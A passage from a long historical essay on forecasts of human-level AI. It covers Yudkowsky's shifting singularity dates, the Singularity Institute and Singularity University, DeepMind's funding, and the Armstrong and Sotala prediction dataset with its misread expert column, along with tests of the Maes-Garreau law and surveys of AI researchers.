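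The Extropian list supports the claim about shared members, since it brought together people who later shaped the rationalist movement, effective altruism and research on AI risk. The claim about eugenics is more contested. Gebru and Torres point out that the biologist Julian Huxley, who promoted the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was also a leading eugenicist. Max More replies in his essay that the modern movement coined the word independently and discovered Huxley's use of it years later, but this doesn't address the resemblance between the ideas. Bostrom answers that transhumanists condemn the racist and coercive programmes of the past and want individuals to choose for themselves. Gebru and Torres don't think individual choice removes the problem, since people's choices can reflect the same prejudices about which lives are better.

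They also cite racism within the movement. In a 1996 message to the Extropian list, Bostrom claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He apologised in January 2023, after learning that someone might publish the message. The message is evidence about Bostrom and what a member felt able to post, but it can't establish what seven different movements believe. In 2023, Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh replied to earlier versions of the argument. They compared it to a conspiracy theory and objected that it leaves out the movement's left-wing tradition, including Hughes's own campaign for equal access.

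In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker argues that the futures technology billionaires promise, including the singularity and the end of death, are scientifically implausible, and that they let wealthy men avoid thinking about their own mortality and about problems they could help to solve now. His argument fits Itskov's offer to put investors first in line for immortality, but it poorly fits the WTA, with its unpaid volunteers and its aim of making enhancement available to everyone. Rich people mostly ignored the transhumanist associations and put their money into companies such as OpenAI and Neuralink instead.

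## The Singularity Institute and Singularity University

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a regular on the Extropian mailing list, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build a superhuman machine as soon as possible. The institute has since changed its name and now campaigns to stop anyone from building one. Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University in 2008 to teach people about fast-growing technologies. It later became a company that sells courses to executives.

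### Yudkowsky's early dates

Yudkowsky was 17 when he announced his essay "Staring Into the Singularity" online. In the announcement, *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996), he offered readers an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" The essay itself contained a calculation, which Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quoted on her blog:

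1. Computing speed doubles with every two years of research.
2. Once machines as intelligent as people do the research, each doubling still takes two years of the machines' own thinking time.
3. Each doubling also makes the machines think twice as fast, so the next one takes half as long by the calendar. The doublings take two years, one year, six months, three months and so on.
4. These periods add up to four years, so computing speed grows without limit within four years of machines matching people.

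Yudkowsky used the computing speeds of the time and an estimate of the brain's processing power to find that "the numbers match in: 2021". AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* treats this as his date for the singularity. But 2021 could instead be the year when computers match the brain, which would put the singularity in 2025. He may not have written those words in 1996, since a commenter on *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* could find no copy of the essay older than 2000.

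The second step is hard to believe because machines that think faster can't get a chip factory built faster, and each doubling may need more research than the last. Papworth was reminded of a joke forecast that a third of the world's population would be Elvis impersonators by 2019.

Yudkowsky's dates soon moved earlier:

| Written | Date for the singularity |
|---|---|
| September 1999 | 2020 without him in charge, though he would like 2005 |
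| January 2000 | A target of 2010, preferably 2005 |
| January 2001 | About 2008, possibly as late as 2020 |
| October 2001 | A 90% chance between 2005 and 2020 |
| January 2002 | Between 2005 and 2020, more likely 2008 to 2015 |

He wasn't modest about his own part in this. In *Re: Singularity?* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he wrote that other AI researchers would need until 2020 to "think their way out of a cardboard box".

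In *Re: What's in store for 2008?* (Yudkowsky, 2001), he explained why his date had moved. He thought he had worked out how to build the machine himself on a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed by three or four orders of magnitude, because neurons fire only about 200 times a second and he thought the brain used so many mainly to compensate for their slowness. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a cut of that size brings the date forward by 15 to 20 years.

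Later that year, in *Re: Posthuman Politics* (Yudkowsky, 2001), he gave the 90% figure and called a singularity in 2050 "absurd", barring a nuclear war or a popular revolt against machines. He accused people who chose such late dates of being afraid to look foolish, and added, "If I'm wrong, I'm wrong." The singularity did not occur between 2005 and 2020, which gives his forecast a very poor Brier score of 0.81.

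Yudkowsky later said he had arrived at the range by starting with his real guess of 2008 to 2015, also given in *Re: When Singularity?* (Yudkowsky, 2002), and moving both ends outwards until a date beyond them seemed unlikely. People who build a range this way usually stop too soon, because they judge what is unlikely by the guess they started from.

Yudkowsky's oldest date, 2021, has turned out to be his most accurate. If Sam Altman was right in July 2026 that the world was already in the singularity, 2021 was five years too early and Yudkowsky's later date, 2008, was 18 years too early. He had chosen the earlier year because of insights that he thought had brought the singularity closer, and the change made his forecast worse.

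### A deadline set by nanotechnology

Yudkowsky made the case for an institute in a book-length document that he announced on New Year's Day 2000. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) insisted that 2010 was a target and that he was describing how to change the future, not predicting it. He had made a similar distinction in *Re: EXTRO4: Timeline to 2020 Project* (Yudkowsky, 1999), writing that a futurist "sees possibilities and a Singularitarian sees goals".

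The target still depended on a forecast, though one about nanotechnology. Yudkowsky expected machines that could rearrange matter atom by atom, and thought someone would almost certainly use them to destroy humanity unless a superhuman AI arrived first and prevented it. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, quotes the reasoning behind the deadline in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022). A trend line for the smallest objects people could manipulate reached the size of an atom in about 2035. Yudkowsky rejected that date because researchers had already moved single atoms with special microscopes. His own guess was "no later than 2010".

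As of 2026, nobody has built such weapons, so the forecast behind the institute's first deadline was wrong. It concerned a technology the institute didn't work on.

The plan was to write a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself repeatedly until it became superhuman. Yudkowsky thought this was too much work for one team. He wanted volunteers to develop the basic software in public, as they had done with the Linux operating system, and businesses to build an industry on it. The first products would help programmers find bugs. Once the industry had produced good enough tools, the institute would pay for the final program and the supercomputers to run it. He expected to start with one or two full-time developers and hoped that Silicon Valley millionaires would eventually provide most of the money.

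He was right that software development would be a good market for AI, and tools that write and correct code are now among the industry's main products. He was also right about the millionaires, since Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, became one of the institute's most important donors.

Yudkowsky abandoned much of the plan within months. Soon after the institute opened in July 2000, he decided that a small private team could write the seed AI without an industry behind it. This is strong evidence of influence by the test applied to the transhumanist groups, because he changed the institute's programme when he changed his estimate of how hard the task was. The team began a new programming language called Flare but didn't produce a seed AI. Garfinkel doubts that its technical work from this period has been of much use to anyone developing AI.

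### From building the machine to preventing harm

In the 2000 plan, AI was meant to provide a rescue from the danger of nanotechnology. Yudkowsky wanted the seed AI to improve itself until "it can decide what to do next". He explained in essays from 2008 that he had once expected a sufficiently intelligent mind to discover what was right and do it.

Yudkowsky began to doubt this soon after the institute opened. A machine can be very good at achieving goals that people would not approve of, and a superhuman machine with slightly wrong goals might kill everyone. In 2001 he published a long proposal for "Friendly AI", meaning AI designed to stay beneficial as it improved itself. On his website, he now calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete".

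At first the institute still planned to build the machine. In 2005, according to Garfinkel, Yudkowsky was looking for a few brilliant programmers for a seed AI project. For several years he believed that a superhuman machine could be fatal, but that his own team should build one because someone less careful might otherwise do so first. The institute's later work was mostly mathematical research on how to give such a machine safe goals.

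The institute's critics included people who took the danger seriously. Holden Karnofsky, who co-ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, declined to recommend it to donors in 2012. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he doubted its competence and asked why programmers couldn't build a "tool" that only gave advice, instead of a machine that acted on its own goals. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, who later wrote the Open Philanthropy review of early AI forecasts, read a draft. He replied that Karnofsky's complaints were generally either correct, especially about the institute's past competence, or ones that it had never answered clearly in writing. Under Muehlhauser, the institute also commissioned a dataset of past AI predictions.

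### The Summits and the sale of the name

Kurzweil, Thiel and Yudkowsky started the Singularity Summit at Stanford in 2006, the year after Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near*. The institute held it every year until 2012, in San Francisco, San Jose or New York. The speakers included believers as well as sceptics such as the roboticist Rodney Brooks.

Kurzweil was the Summit's most famous founder, and outsiders often assumed that Yudkowsky was his follower. The science writer John Horgan made this mistake when he interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008. He admits in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that the conversation went badly.

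Yudkowsky divides ideas about the singularity into three schools. Kurzweil belongs to "Accelerating Change", in which technology follows a smooth curve that forecasters can extend to a date such as 2045. Vinge represents the "Event Horizon", beyond which nobody can predict what superhuman minds will do. Yudkowsky is closest to Good's "Intelligence Explosion", which gives no date because the explosion could begin whenever someone writes the right program.

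Yudkowsky also had little patience with popular forecasting. When someone asked him in May 2006, the month of the first Summit, whether to warn the public about irresponsible predictions, he answered in *Re: Anti-singularity spam* (Yudkowsky, 2006) that popular futurism was "screwed up far beyond the point where I could repair it".

Singularity University bought the Summit in December 2012. The institute planned to spend the money on its own research and was looking for mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists, according to the press release reposted in 33rd Square's *Singularity University Keeps On Acquiring* (2012). It also agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations, and on 30 January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

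The contract was one reason for the choice of name. Another, according to MIRI (2013), was that researchers had said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded too narrow or "partisan". MIRI had already handed its courses on clear thinking to the Center for Applied Rationality, and now described research as its "singular focus". *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (MIRI, 2013) explains that the new website featured the research most prominently and moved the Summit talks to an archive. A missed date doesn't seem to have prompted these changes, since the 2010 target had passed more than two years earlier and Yudkowsky had disowned the writings that contained it.

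### What Yudkowsky says about dates now

In his 2021 essay on biological forecasts, Yudkowsky called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". He worried that if he turned his intuitions into numbers, the numbers would be worse than the intuitions. He also said that thinking about AI dates was bad for people's mental health. Even so, he made clear that he expected human-level AI sooner than Cotra did.

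The essay includes a joke at his own expense about "a certain teenaged futurist" who predicted in 1999 that superhuman AI would arrive in 2020 and that a war would be fought with nanotechnology before 2015. He answers an imaginary critic by saying that almost nobody attached probabilities to such forecasts in 1999, so it would be unfair to expect it of a 19-year-old. That excuse is reasonable for 1999 but doesn't cover October 2001, when he put 90% of the probability on the years from 2005 to 2020.

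Garfinkel argues that Yudkowsky's early forecasts still matter because they resemble his recent ones. At 20, Yudkowsky was confident that nanotechnology would soon kill everyone by default, and he now says nearly the same about AI. Garfinkel admits that he picked unflattering examples. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he was very young, called some of his dates "only a guess", and has repeatedly disowned them.

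They are right that people can learn from their mistakes, and a forecaster who says "I was wrong" deserves more trust than one who rescores the prediction. But disowning a forecast doesn't remove it from the forecaster's record. Yudkowsky's record is a good reason not to defer to his confidence. It is much weaker evidence about whether his arguments about AI are sound, since he no longer relies on the reasoning that led him to predict 2008.

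In 2017 Yudkowsky bet the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would end the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan paid him $100, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if it hasn't. He warned people not to read the bet as a considered forecast. He had been joking that Caplan's habit of winning bets might save the world.

MIRI has moved further from its original purpose. In 2024 it put public campaigning ahead of technical research, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international ban on building superhuman AI. They say they can predict what such a machine will do but not when it will arrive.

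### Singularity University

Diamandis had already co-founded the X Prize, a competition for private spacecraft, and a university for the space industry. He and Kurzweil opened Singularity University at a NASA research centre in California. It had no accreditation and awarded no degrees. The first summer programme, in 2009, took 40 students for nine weeks and charged them $25,000 each. They attended lectures on subjects such as AI, biotechnology, nanotechnology and energy, then worked in teams on projects meant to help a billion people within ten years. One team's idea became Getaround, a company that lets people rent out their cars.

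Executives could take a shorter course of about a week for roughly $12,000 to $15,000. The university taught them that many technologies improve exponentially and that managers who expect steady progress will react too late. Kurzweil had begun studying trends for much the same reason.

The university also used Kurzweil's record to promote his forecasts. In January 2015 its news site, Singularity Hub, published an article in which Diamandis credited him with "a stunning 86% accuracy rate" before listing his predictions for the next 25 years. Diamandis didn't mention that Kurzweil had graded the predictions himself, and he described them as predictions made since the 1990s, although they were all for 2009.

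Singularity University became a for-profit company a few years after it opened. Google paid for the summer students from 2015, but later withdrew its grant. In February 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported the withdrawal, along with allegations that a teacher had sexually assaulted a student, that an executive had committed theft, and that staff had faced discrimination. The company had just raised $32 million from investors, but it soon cut jobs, and its chief executive left in 2019. By the mid-2020s it called itself Singularity and mainly sold training to companies and executives.

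Both organisations began by expecting superhuman machines within decades. Yudkowsky thought the machines might arrive suddenly and kill everyone, so he wanted researchers to solve the problem beforehand. Kurzweil and Diamandis expected a gradual and mostly welcome change, which managers could prepare for year by year. These beliefs about how the singularity would happen explain the difference between the organisations better than their predicted dates do. The university could have taught nearly the same course if Kurzweil had predicted human-level machines for 2059, because its customers wanted to know about the next five or ten years.

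### From the Summit to DeepMind

Kurzweil's forecast also influenced Shane Legg, a New Zealand computer scientist who helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence". Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2023 that he had formed his views in about 2001, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The book convinced him that computing power and the amount of data in the world would both grow exponentially for decades. He reasoned that learning methods able to use both would become very valuable, so people would find them. He expected that in the 2020s it would be possible to train a machine on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime.

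Legg defines AGI as a machine that can do the kinds of mental tasks people typically can. In a 2011 interview, he gave a 10% chance of human-level machines by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. His median was still 2028 when he spoke to Patel. Since no such machine existed by 2018, his Brier score for that year is 0.01. One easy question is little evidence of accuracy, but Legg left far more room for being wrong than Yudkowsky had.

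At the end of 2011 Legg also made a shorter-term forecast. He expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language instead of having them programmed in. DeepMind's Gato came closest in 2022. It could caption images, hold a simple conversation, play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm, but it couldn't hear. Even if Gato counts without hearing, his forecast was more than two years too early.

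Legg founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, and Hassabis has said that they saw AGI as a project of about twenty years. Few investors would then have taken such a company seriously. Hassabis has said that he and Legg went to the 2010 Singularity Summit, where both gave talks, partly to meet Thiel. Thiel invited speakers to a party at his house, where Hassabis, knowing that Thiel had played chess seriously, talked to him about why the bishop and the knight balance each other so well. That got him a proper meeting the next day. Thiel invested, and Google bought the company in 2014.

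Legg's forecast of 2028 and Kurzweil's of 2029 are therefore not independent. Hassabis, who now predicts 2028 or 2029, has worked with Legg since before they founded DeepMind. DeepMind's founders chose to look for an investor at the Summit, though they might have found another without it. In 2023 Altman wrote that he thought Yudkowsky had done more to speed up AGI than anyone else, partly by helping DeepMind get funding and getting many of OpenAI's founders interested in AGI.

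## What a collection of 95 predictions showed

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used the Singularity Institute's dataset of past predictions to study AI forecasters as a group. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, they argued that experts' dates for human-level AI look just like non-experts', and that both groups favour dates 15 to 25 years ahead. The claim about experts came from a misread spreadsheet column, but people still repeat it.

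### Turning statements into dates

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature for the institute and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave some idea of when human-level AI would arrive. Stuart Armstrong, who also organised the scoring of Kurzweil's predictions, reduced each of the 95 to a single year:

- If someone gave a range, he took the midpoint.
- If someone gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.
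- If the source reported the views of several experts, he took the median expert's date.
- If someone predicted only a weaker or a superhuman AI, he used that date unchanged. There were few of either, in roughly equal numbers.

Some of the resulting dates are ones that nobody gave. "Within thirty years" could mean a range with a midpoint 15 years away or a deadline 30 years away, and Armstrong had to decide from the context. AI Impacts' later re-analysis, *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, gives the example of two people who say "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years". They probably mean much the same, but the midpoint rule could put their predictions 50 years apart.

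### Why expertise might not help

Armstrong and Sotala had reasons, independent of their data, to expect poor forecasts. Psychologists have found that experts judge best when a task repeats, can be broken into parts, and quickly shows them whether they were right. A weather forecaster who predicts rain finds out the next day and can adjust, but someone who predicts human-level AI may wait decades for a single result. Only one of the conditions Armstrong and Sotala considered clearly favoured AI forecasters, namely that people expect them to make some errors.

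Forecasters can improve their chances of being right by dividing the problem into parts, as Moravec did when he estimated the brain's computing power and the price of computers separately. Each part can then be compared with data. Armstrong and Sotala were surprised by how many forecasters hadn't tried this. They cited Good's 1962 guess and one in an unpublished manuscript by Armstrong himself as predictions based only on the author's feelings.

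They also distinguished between "grind", work that will succeed given enough effort and money, and "insight", which requires a new idea. Managers can often estimate how long grind will take, but insight is much harder to predict. Armstrong and Sotala gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, since mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem. A forecast that human-level AI will arrive once computers are fast enough treats the whole problem as grind. They accepted such forecasts only if the author had shown that no new ideas were needed, which many had not done.

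### The misread column

The 95 predicted dates varied widely. Forecasters often differed by fifty years, and seven of the dates fell after 2100. Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert. Of the expert predictions, 21 (34%) gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead, compared with 13 (39%) of the non-expert ones. The graphs for the two groups looked almost identical, so Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added nothing.

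Katja Grace, who worked on AI Impacts' version of the data, showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that Armstrong and Sotala had not compared experts with non-experts. She noticed that the published spreadsheet recorded how people had reached their predictions, using labels such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority", but not who was an expert. The label "expert authority" was on 62 predictions, the same as the supposed number of experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

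The "expert" label apparently meant that a prediction relied on unexplained expert opinion, either the author's own or someone else's. An expert who gave reasons was therefore put in the "non-expert" group. Kurzweil, Moravec, Good and two others appeared in both groups because they had explained their reasoning only on some occasions. Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the disputed *Life* article about Minsky, counted as an expert, while the AI researcher Marcus Hutter did not.

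Grace found only about ten classifications that were obviously doubtful, so the label did overlap with real expertise. But she thought the match was too poor for the result to be much evidence about experts. Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by what each person did, separating people who worked specifically on AGI from other AI researchers. The table adds AI Impacts' median dates for predictions made since 2000:

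| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The groups now look quite different, but they are small. The percentages fit groups of 13, 22, 15 and eight predictions, so the 54% would be seven predictions out of 13 and the 13% would be one out of eight. If those sizes are right, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between AGI researchers and other AI researchers about one time in six.

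The correction removes the evidence that experts and non-experts predict alike, but it doesn't show that experts are more accurate. AGI researchers may predict differently from everyone else because they know more, or their predictions may be further from the truth.

Armstrong and colleagues repeated the original finding in 2014, before Grace found the error. Sarma and colleagues repeated it in 2026, almost ten years after she published the correction. They quote the claim that expert forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions", and cite the paper when they rate specific AGI dates as an unreliable signal. Their rating doesn't depend on this finding, because they also point out that the dates change greatly with the assumptions behind them.

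The comparison with failed predictions is also flawed. By 2012, 15 of the predictions had failed, and they looked so similar to the rest that Armstrong and Sotala thought newer predictions probably suffered from the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow. Suppose that in 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, three people predict AI in 10, 20 and 30 years respectively. By the end of 2010, three of the four 10-year predictions have failed, along with two of the four 20-year predictions and one of the four 30-year predictions. The failed predictions have shorter time horizons on average than the full set, even though the forecasters' habits never changed.

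In 2012, the failures looked just like the full set, which suggests that people's habits *have* changed. But with only 15 failures, the resemblance is weak evidence.

### What a cleaner set shows

AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results that Wang and Potter had entered as single predictions, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and entries that weren't really about general AI. It also added a few missing predictions, which brought the total to 65. For each, it recorded the first year in which the person implied that human-level AI was more likely than not. The median was 2037. Armstrong's method gave a median of 2030, the same as in the original set.

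Forecasters before and after 2000 expected AI to be about equally far off. For any given number of years, the share of predictions that put AI within that time differed between the two groups by at most about 15 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The correlation between the year a prediction was made and the number of years until its predicted date was only 0.13, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

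The six predictions made before 1980 were the exception. All six were for dates less than 30 years ahead, and 30 years was the median for the whole set. The probability of this happening by chance is 1/2⁶, or about 1.6%. But the researchers in Michie's 1972 poll were less optimistic than these six.

AI Impacts found a similar difference in later years when it compared seven surveys with public statements from roughly similar people. Three surveys had median dates 7, 11 and 23 years later than the statements, one had a date two years earlier, and three fell within the range of the statements. AI Impacts put the typical gap at about a decade, but it is closer to six years if the three surveys within the range are counted as zero.

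### Who makes a public prediction?

People who expect early dates may be more likely to publish them, which could explain the gap between statements and surveys. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several possible reasons. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has an urgent reason to write about it, while someone who expects it in 80 years may never mention it. Publishers like alarming claims. People also tend to state opinions that they think others don't share, which could favour very late dates as well as very early ones.

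Suppose ten people write books about life in 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of the twenty-first century. The five who expect it before 2050 will describe it, but the others will probably leave it out, so anyone collecting predictions from these books will find only the five early ones.

Collectors can make this worse by recording only one side of a disagreement. The original dataset included Kurzweil's bet that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, but not Kapor's view that none would. It also included several predictions of 70 years from people who had apparently been asked to choose between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never". It listed those who chose the first answer as predicting 70 years and omitted the rest. AI Impacts corrected at least some of these errors.

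Optimism may also affect who becomes an expert. People who think human-level AI is achievable soon have more reason to work on AI, especially AGI. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* notes that AGI researchers' median date is about two decades earlier than other AI researchers', and that people outside the field give later dates still. This could be because optimists choose the field or because AGI researchers know more, and the data can't separate these explanations.

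AI and AGI researchers made 29 of the 41 predictions dated since 2000, so any bias they share could move the overall median by decades. Comparing statements with surveys would not reveal that bias, because about 80% of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded were also aimed at AI or AGI researchers.

The predictions also came from a narrow set of people. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts he examined came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, or people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The 95 predictions were also a small share of those published. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), AI Impacts reported that around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI, of varying quality, had been made by 2018.

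### Do people predict AI for just before they die?

In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk in Austria called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". She had looked for everyone who had publicly predicted mind uploading and compared their predicted dates with the years they would turn 70. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the two matched in every case.

Kevin Kelly, an editor of Wired magazine, turned this observation into a law in 2007. He named it after Maes and Joel Garreau, a journalist who had noticed the same hope among people awaiting the singularity. *The Maes-Garreau Point* defines the point as the latest date a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive. The Maes-Garreau law holds that "most favorable predictions about future technology" will fall before that date. Kelly thought even people who don't hope for immortality might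 make such predictions, because they find it hard to imagine the world after their deaths.

The original evidence is thin. Maes didn't write up her talk or keep her data. Kelly collected predictions of the singularity and found that half of them, not most, fell within the author's lifetime. Even this result assumed that every author would live to 100. Kurzweil, for example, was born in 1948, so his predicted singularity in 2045 falls within his lifetime if he lives to 100 but not if he dies at 90. Kelly's chart also reduced some broad forecasts to one early year. It listed Bostrom under 2004, although he had argued for expecting superhuman AI at some time in the first third of the century.

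Armstrong and Sotala tested whether people tend to predict that human-level AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. They used 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) were within five years of the predictor's expected death. About 18% would have been that close if the dates had been spread evenly from 30 years before expected death to 30 years after, so there was little sign of such a tendency.

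AI Impacts checked whether older people expected AI sooner. If everyone expected to live to 80 and predicted AI for the year they turned 80, a 30-year-old would say 50 years and a 60-year-old would say 20, so the correlation between age and the predicted number of years until AI would be −1. The actual correlation was −0.017, or practically zero. A few very distant predictions could be hiding a weak relationship, but a strong one like the one Maes described should still have been visible.

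Both tests check whether people predict a date near their own death. Kelly's law requires only that the date fall within their lifetime, as it does for almost any 40-year-old who predicts AI in 20 years. The law could therefore be true even if wishful thinking played no part in the predictions.

Neither test covers the predictions Maes studied. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* points out that uploading might save a person from death directly, while human-level AI would not. People who want to live forever therefore have a stronger motive to expect uploading before they die. Dmitry Itskov, who worked backwards from the year by which he wanted to be immortal, fits the pattern. To find out whether he is typical, someone would have to repeat Maes's comparison and keep the data.

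### Is AI always twenty years away?

People often joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala repeat the cynical explanation that a researcher who says "twenty years" makes the work sound important but will probably retire before anyone can prove the date wrong.

The original data give the joke some support. In the two supposed groups combined, 34 of the 95 predictions, or 36%, were for 16 to 25 years ahead. This count doesn't depend on the misread column, and after Armstrong regrouped the predictions, he still saw a preference for 10 to 25 years in every group except "others". But nearly two-thirds of the predictions fell outside the 16-to-25-year range. The midpoint rule may also have enlarged the cluster, since Armstrong could have coded "within forty years" as 20.

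The data can't support the word "always", because that would require many predictions from each decade and the cleaned set has only six from before 1980. Most of the others were made within 20 years of one another, which is too short a period to show whether forecasters keep moving the date back.

Even if they did, they wouldn't necessarily be irrational. Suppose someone thinks human-level AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, provided it hasn't arrived already. Her median forecast is 20 years away, because the chance of it not arriving within 20 years is 0.966²⁰, or about 50%. If ten years pass without human-level AI and she learns nothing else, her median will still be 20 years away. She is consistent, but her forecast doesn't reflect anything researchers achieved in those ten years.

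Some forecasters haven't behaved this way. Kurzweil's date for human-level machines was 30 years away in 1999 and is three years away now. Forecast dates in general have also moved closer since Wang and Potter collected their predictions. Sarma and colleagues report that expert forecasts shifted from mid-century towards the near term over the five years to early 2026, when prediction markets and models based on computing power put AGI in the 2030s.

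Armstrong and Sotala treated the cluster as a warning sign, but it could still prove accurate. A prediction made in 2010 for 16 to 25 years ahead refers to 2026 to 2035, when many of the predictions in the cluster can be checked. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* similarly argues that the whole collection may still be informative as a group, even though the dates disagree so much that many of them must be wrong by decades.

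## Surveys of researchers and panels of forecasters

Surveys include people who would never publish a prediction, so they avoid some of the bias in collections of public predictions. In the largest series of surveys, AI researchers' predicted dates for human-level machines have moved earlier twice since 2022, but the wording of the question can still change their answers by decades.

### Six surveys

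In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled four groups and reported a median of 2040 to 2050 for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence, and 2075 for a 90% chance. Among people who had attended conferences on AGI, 65% replied, and their median for an even chance was 2040. Among the 100 most cited AI authors, 29% replied, with a median of 2050. The AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 answers, so its earlier forecasts had more weight in the combined results than its share of the field warranted.

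AI Impacts has since run four larger surveys under Katja Grace, inviting everyone it could contact who had recently published at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the results of the first, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports those of the third. *Forecasting AI Progress* describes a similar survey that Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran in 2019.

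| Survey | Researchers answered | Results published | Answers | What machines must be able to do | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–2013 | 2014, in full 2016 | 170 | Most professions at least as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| AI Impacts | May–June 2016 | 2017 | 352 | Every task better and more cheaply than human workers (HLMI) | 2061 |
| *Forecasting AI Progress* | Mostly September–October 2019 | 2022 | 296 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them | 2060 |
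| AI Impacts | June–August 2022 | 2022 | 738 | HLMI | 2060 |
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | 2024 | 2,778 | HLMI | 2047 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | September 2026 | 1,580 | HLMI | 2042 |

AI Impacts published the newest date 21 months after researchers gave it. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) covered it in the Hungarian press. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated 2047 as the latest result from a large survey, although researchers had given the newer survey's earlier date more than a year before. Neither date reflects researchers' views in late 2026.

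In a smaller poll in October 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published on AI, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the respondents, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five. In total, 66% thought AGI already existed or would by 2031. But 52.4% of all respondents said AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must hold both views. They may expect the breakthrough soon, or some may have answered carelessly. The poll's definition of AGI is also much easier to satisfy than that of HLMI, so the results don't show that the 2042 date has moved ten years earlier.

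The 2019 result suggests that researchers don't always pay much attention to definitions. Zhang and colleagues asked about a much easier target than HLMI, which should have produced an earlier date if nothing else had changed. They got 2060, almost the same as the 2058 they get when they analyse the 2016 survey by the same method. It seems more likely that many researchers were forecasting a general idea of very capable AI than that they had become more pessimistic by just enough to cancel out the easier target.

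### From three answers to a date

The date of 2047 is not the middle respondent's date, although people often describe it that way. AI Impacts calculates it from all the respondents' probabilities:

1. Half the respondents give the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years or similar periods. The other half say how many years it will take to reach a probability of 10%, 50% and 90%.
2. Analysts fit a smooth curve through each person's three points. They use a gamma distribution, a family of curves that rise from 0% towards 100%, with one number setting the shape and another the scale.
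3. They average the curves year by year. If *Fᵢ(t)* is the probability that person *i* gives for year *t*, the group's probability is:

P(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] ÷ n

4. The published date is the year in which *P(t)* reaches 50%.

If one researcher gives a 95% chance of HLMI by 2040 and two others give 20%, the average is 45%. The group's 50% date therefore falls soon after 2040, even though two of the three think HLMI by then is unlikely. Zhang and colleagues instead took the median shape and the median scale across all respondents, which makes extreme answers matter less. This made little difference to the 50% date but more difference far from the middle, where their curve rose more steeply.

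The gamma curve also assumes that HLMI is certain to arrive eventually. It cannot properly represent the views of respondents who think HLMI may never arrive, so the later parts of the curve are less reliable than the 50% date.

The format of the question affects the forecast more than the method of averaging does. In the 2019 survey, respondents who supplied years gave dates 57% closer than those who supplied probabilities, after allowing for their backgrounds. At that rate, a wait of 40 years in the probability format becomes about 17 years in the other. AI Impacts assigns the formats at random and combines the answers, so its headline dates fall between those the two formats would produce separately.

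### Who replied

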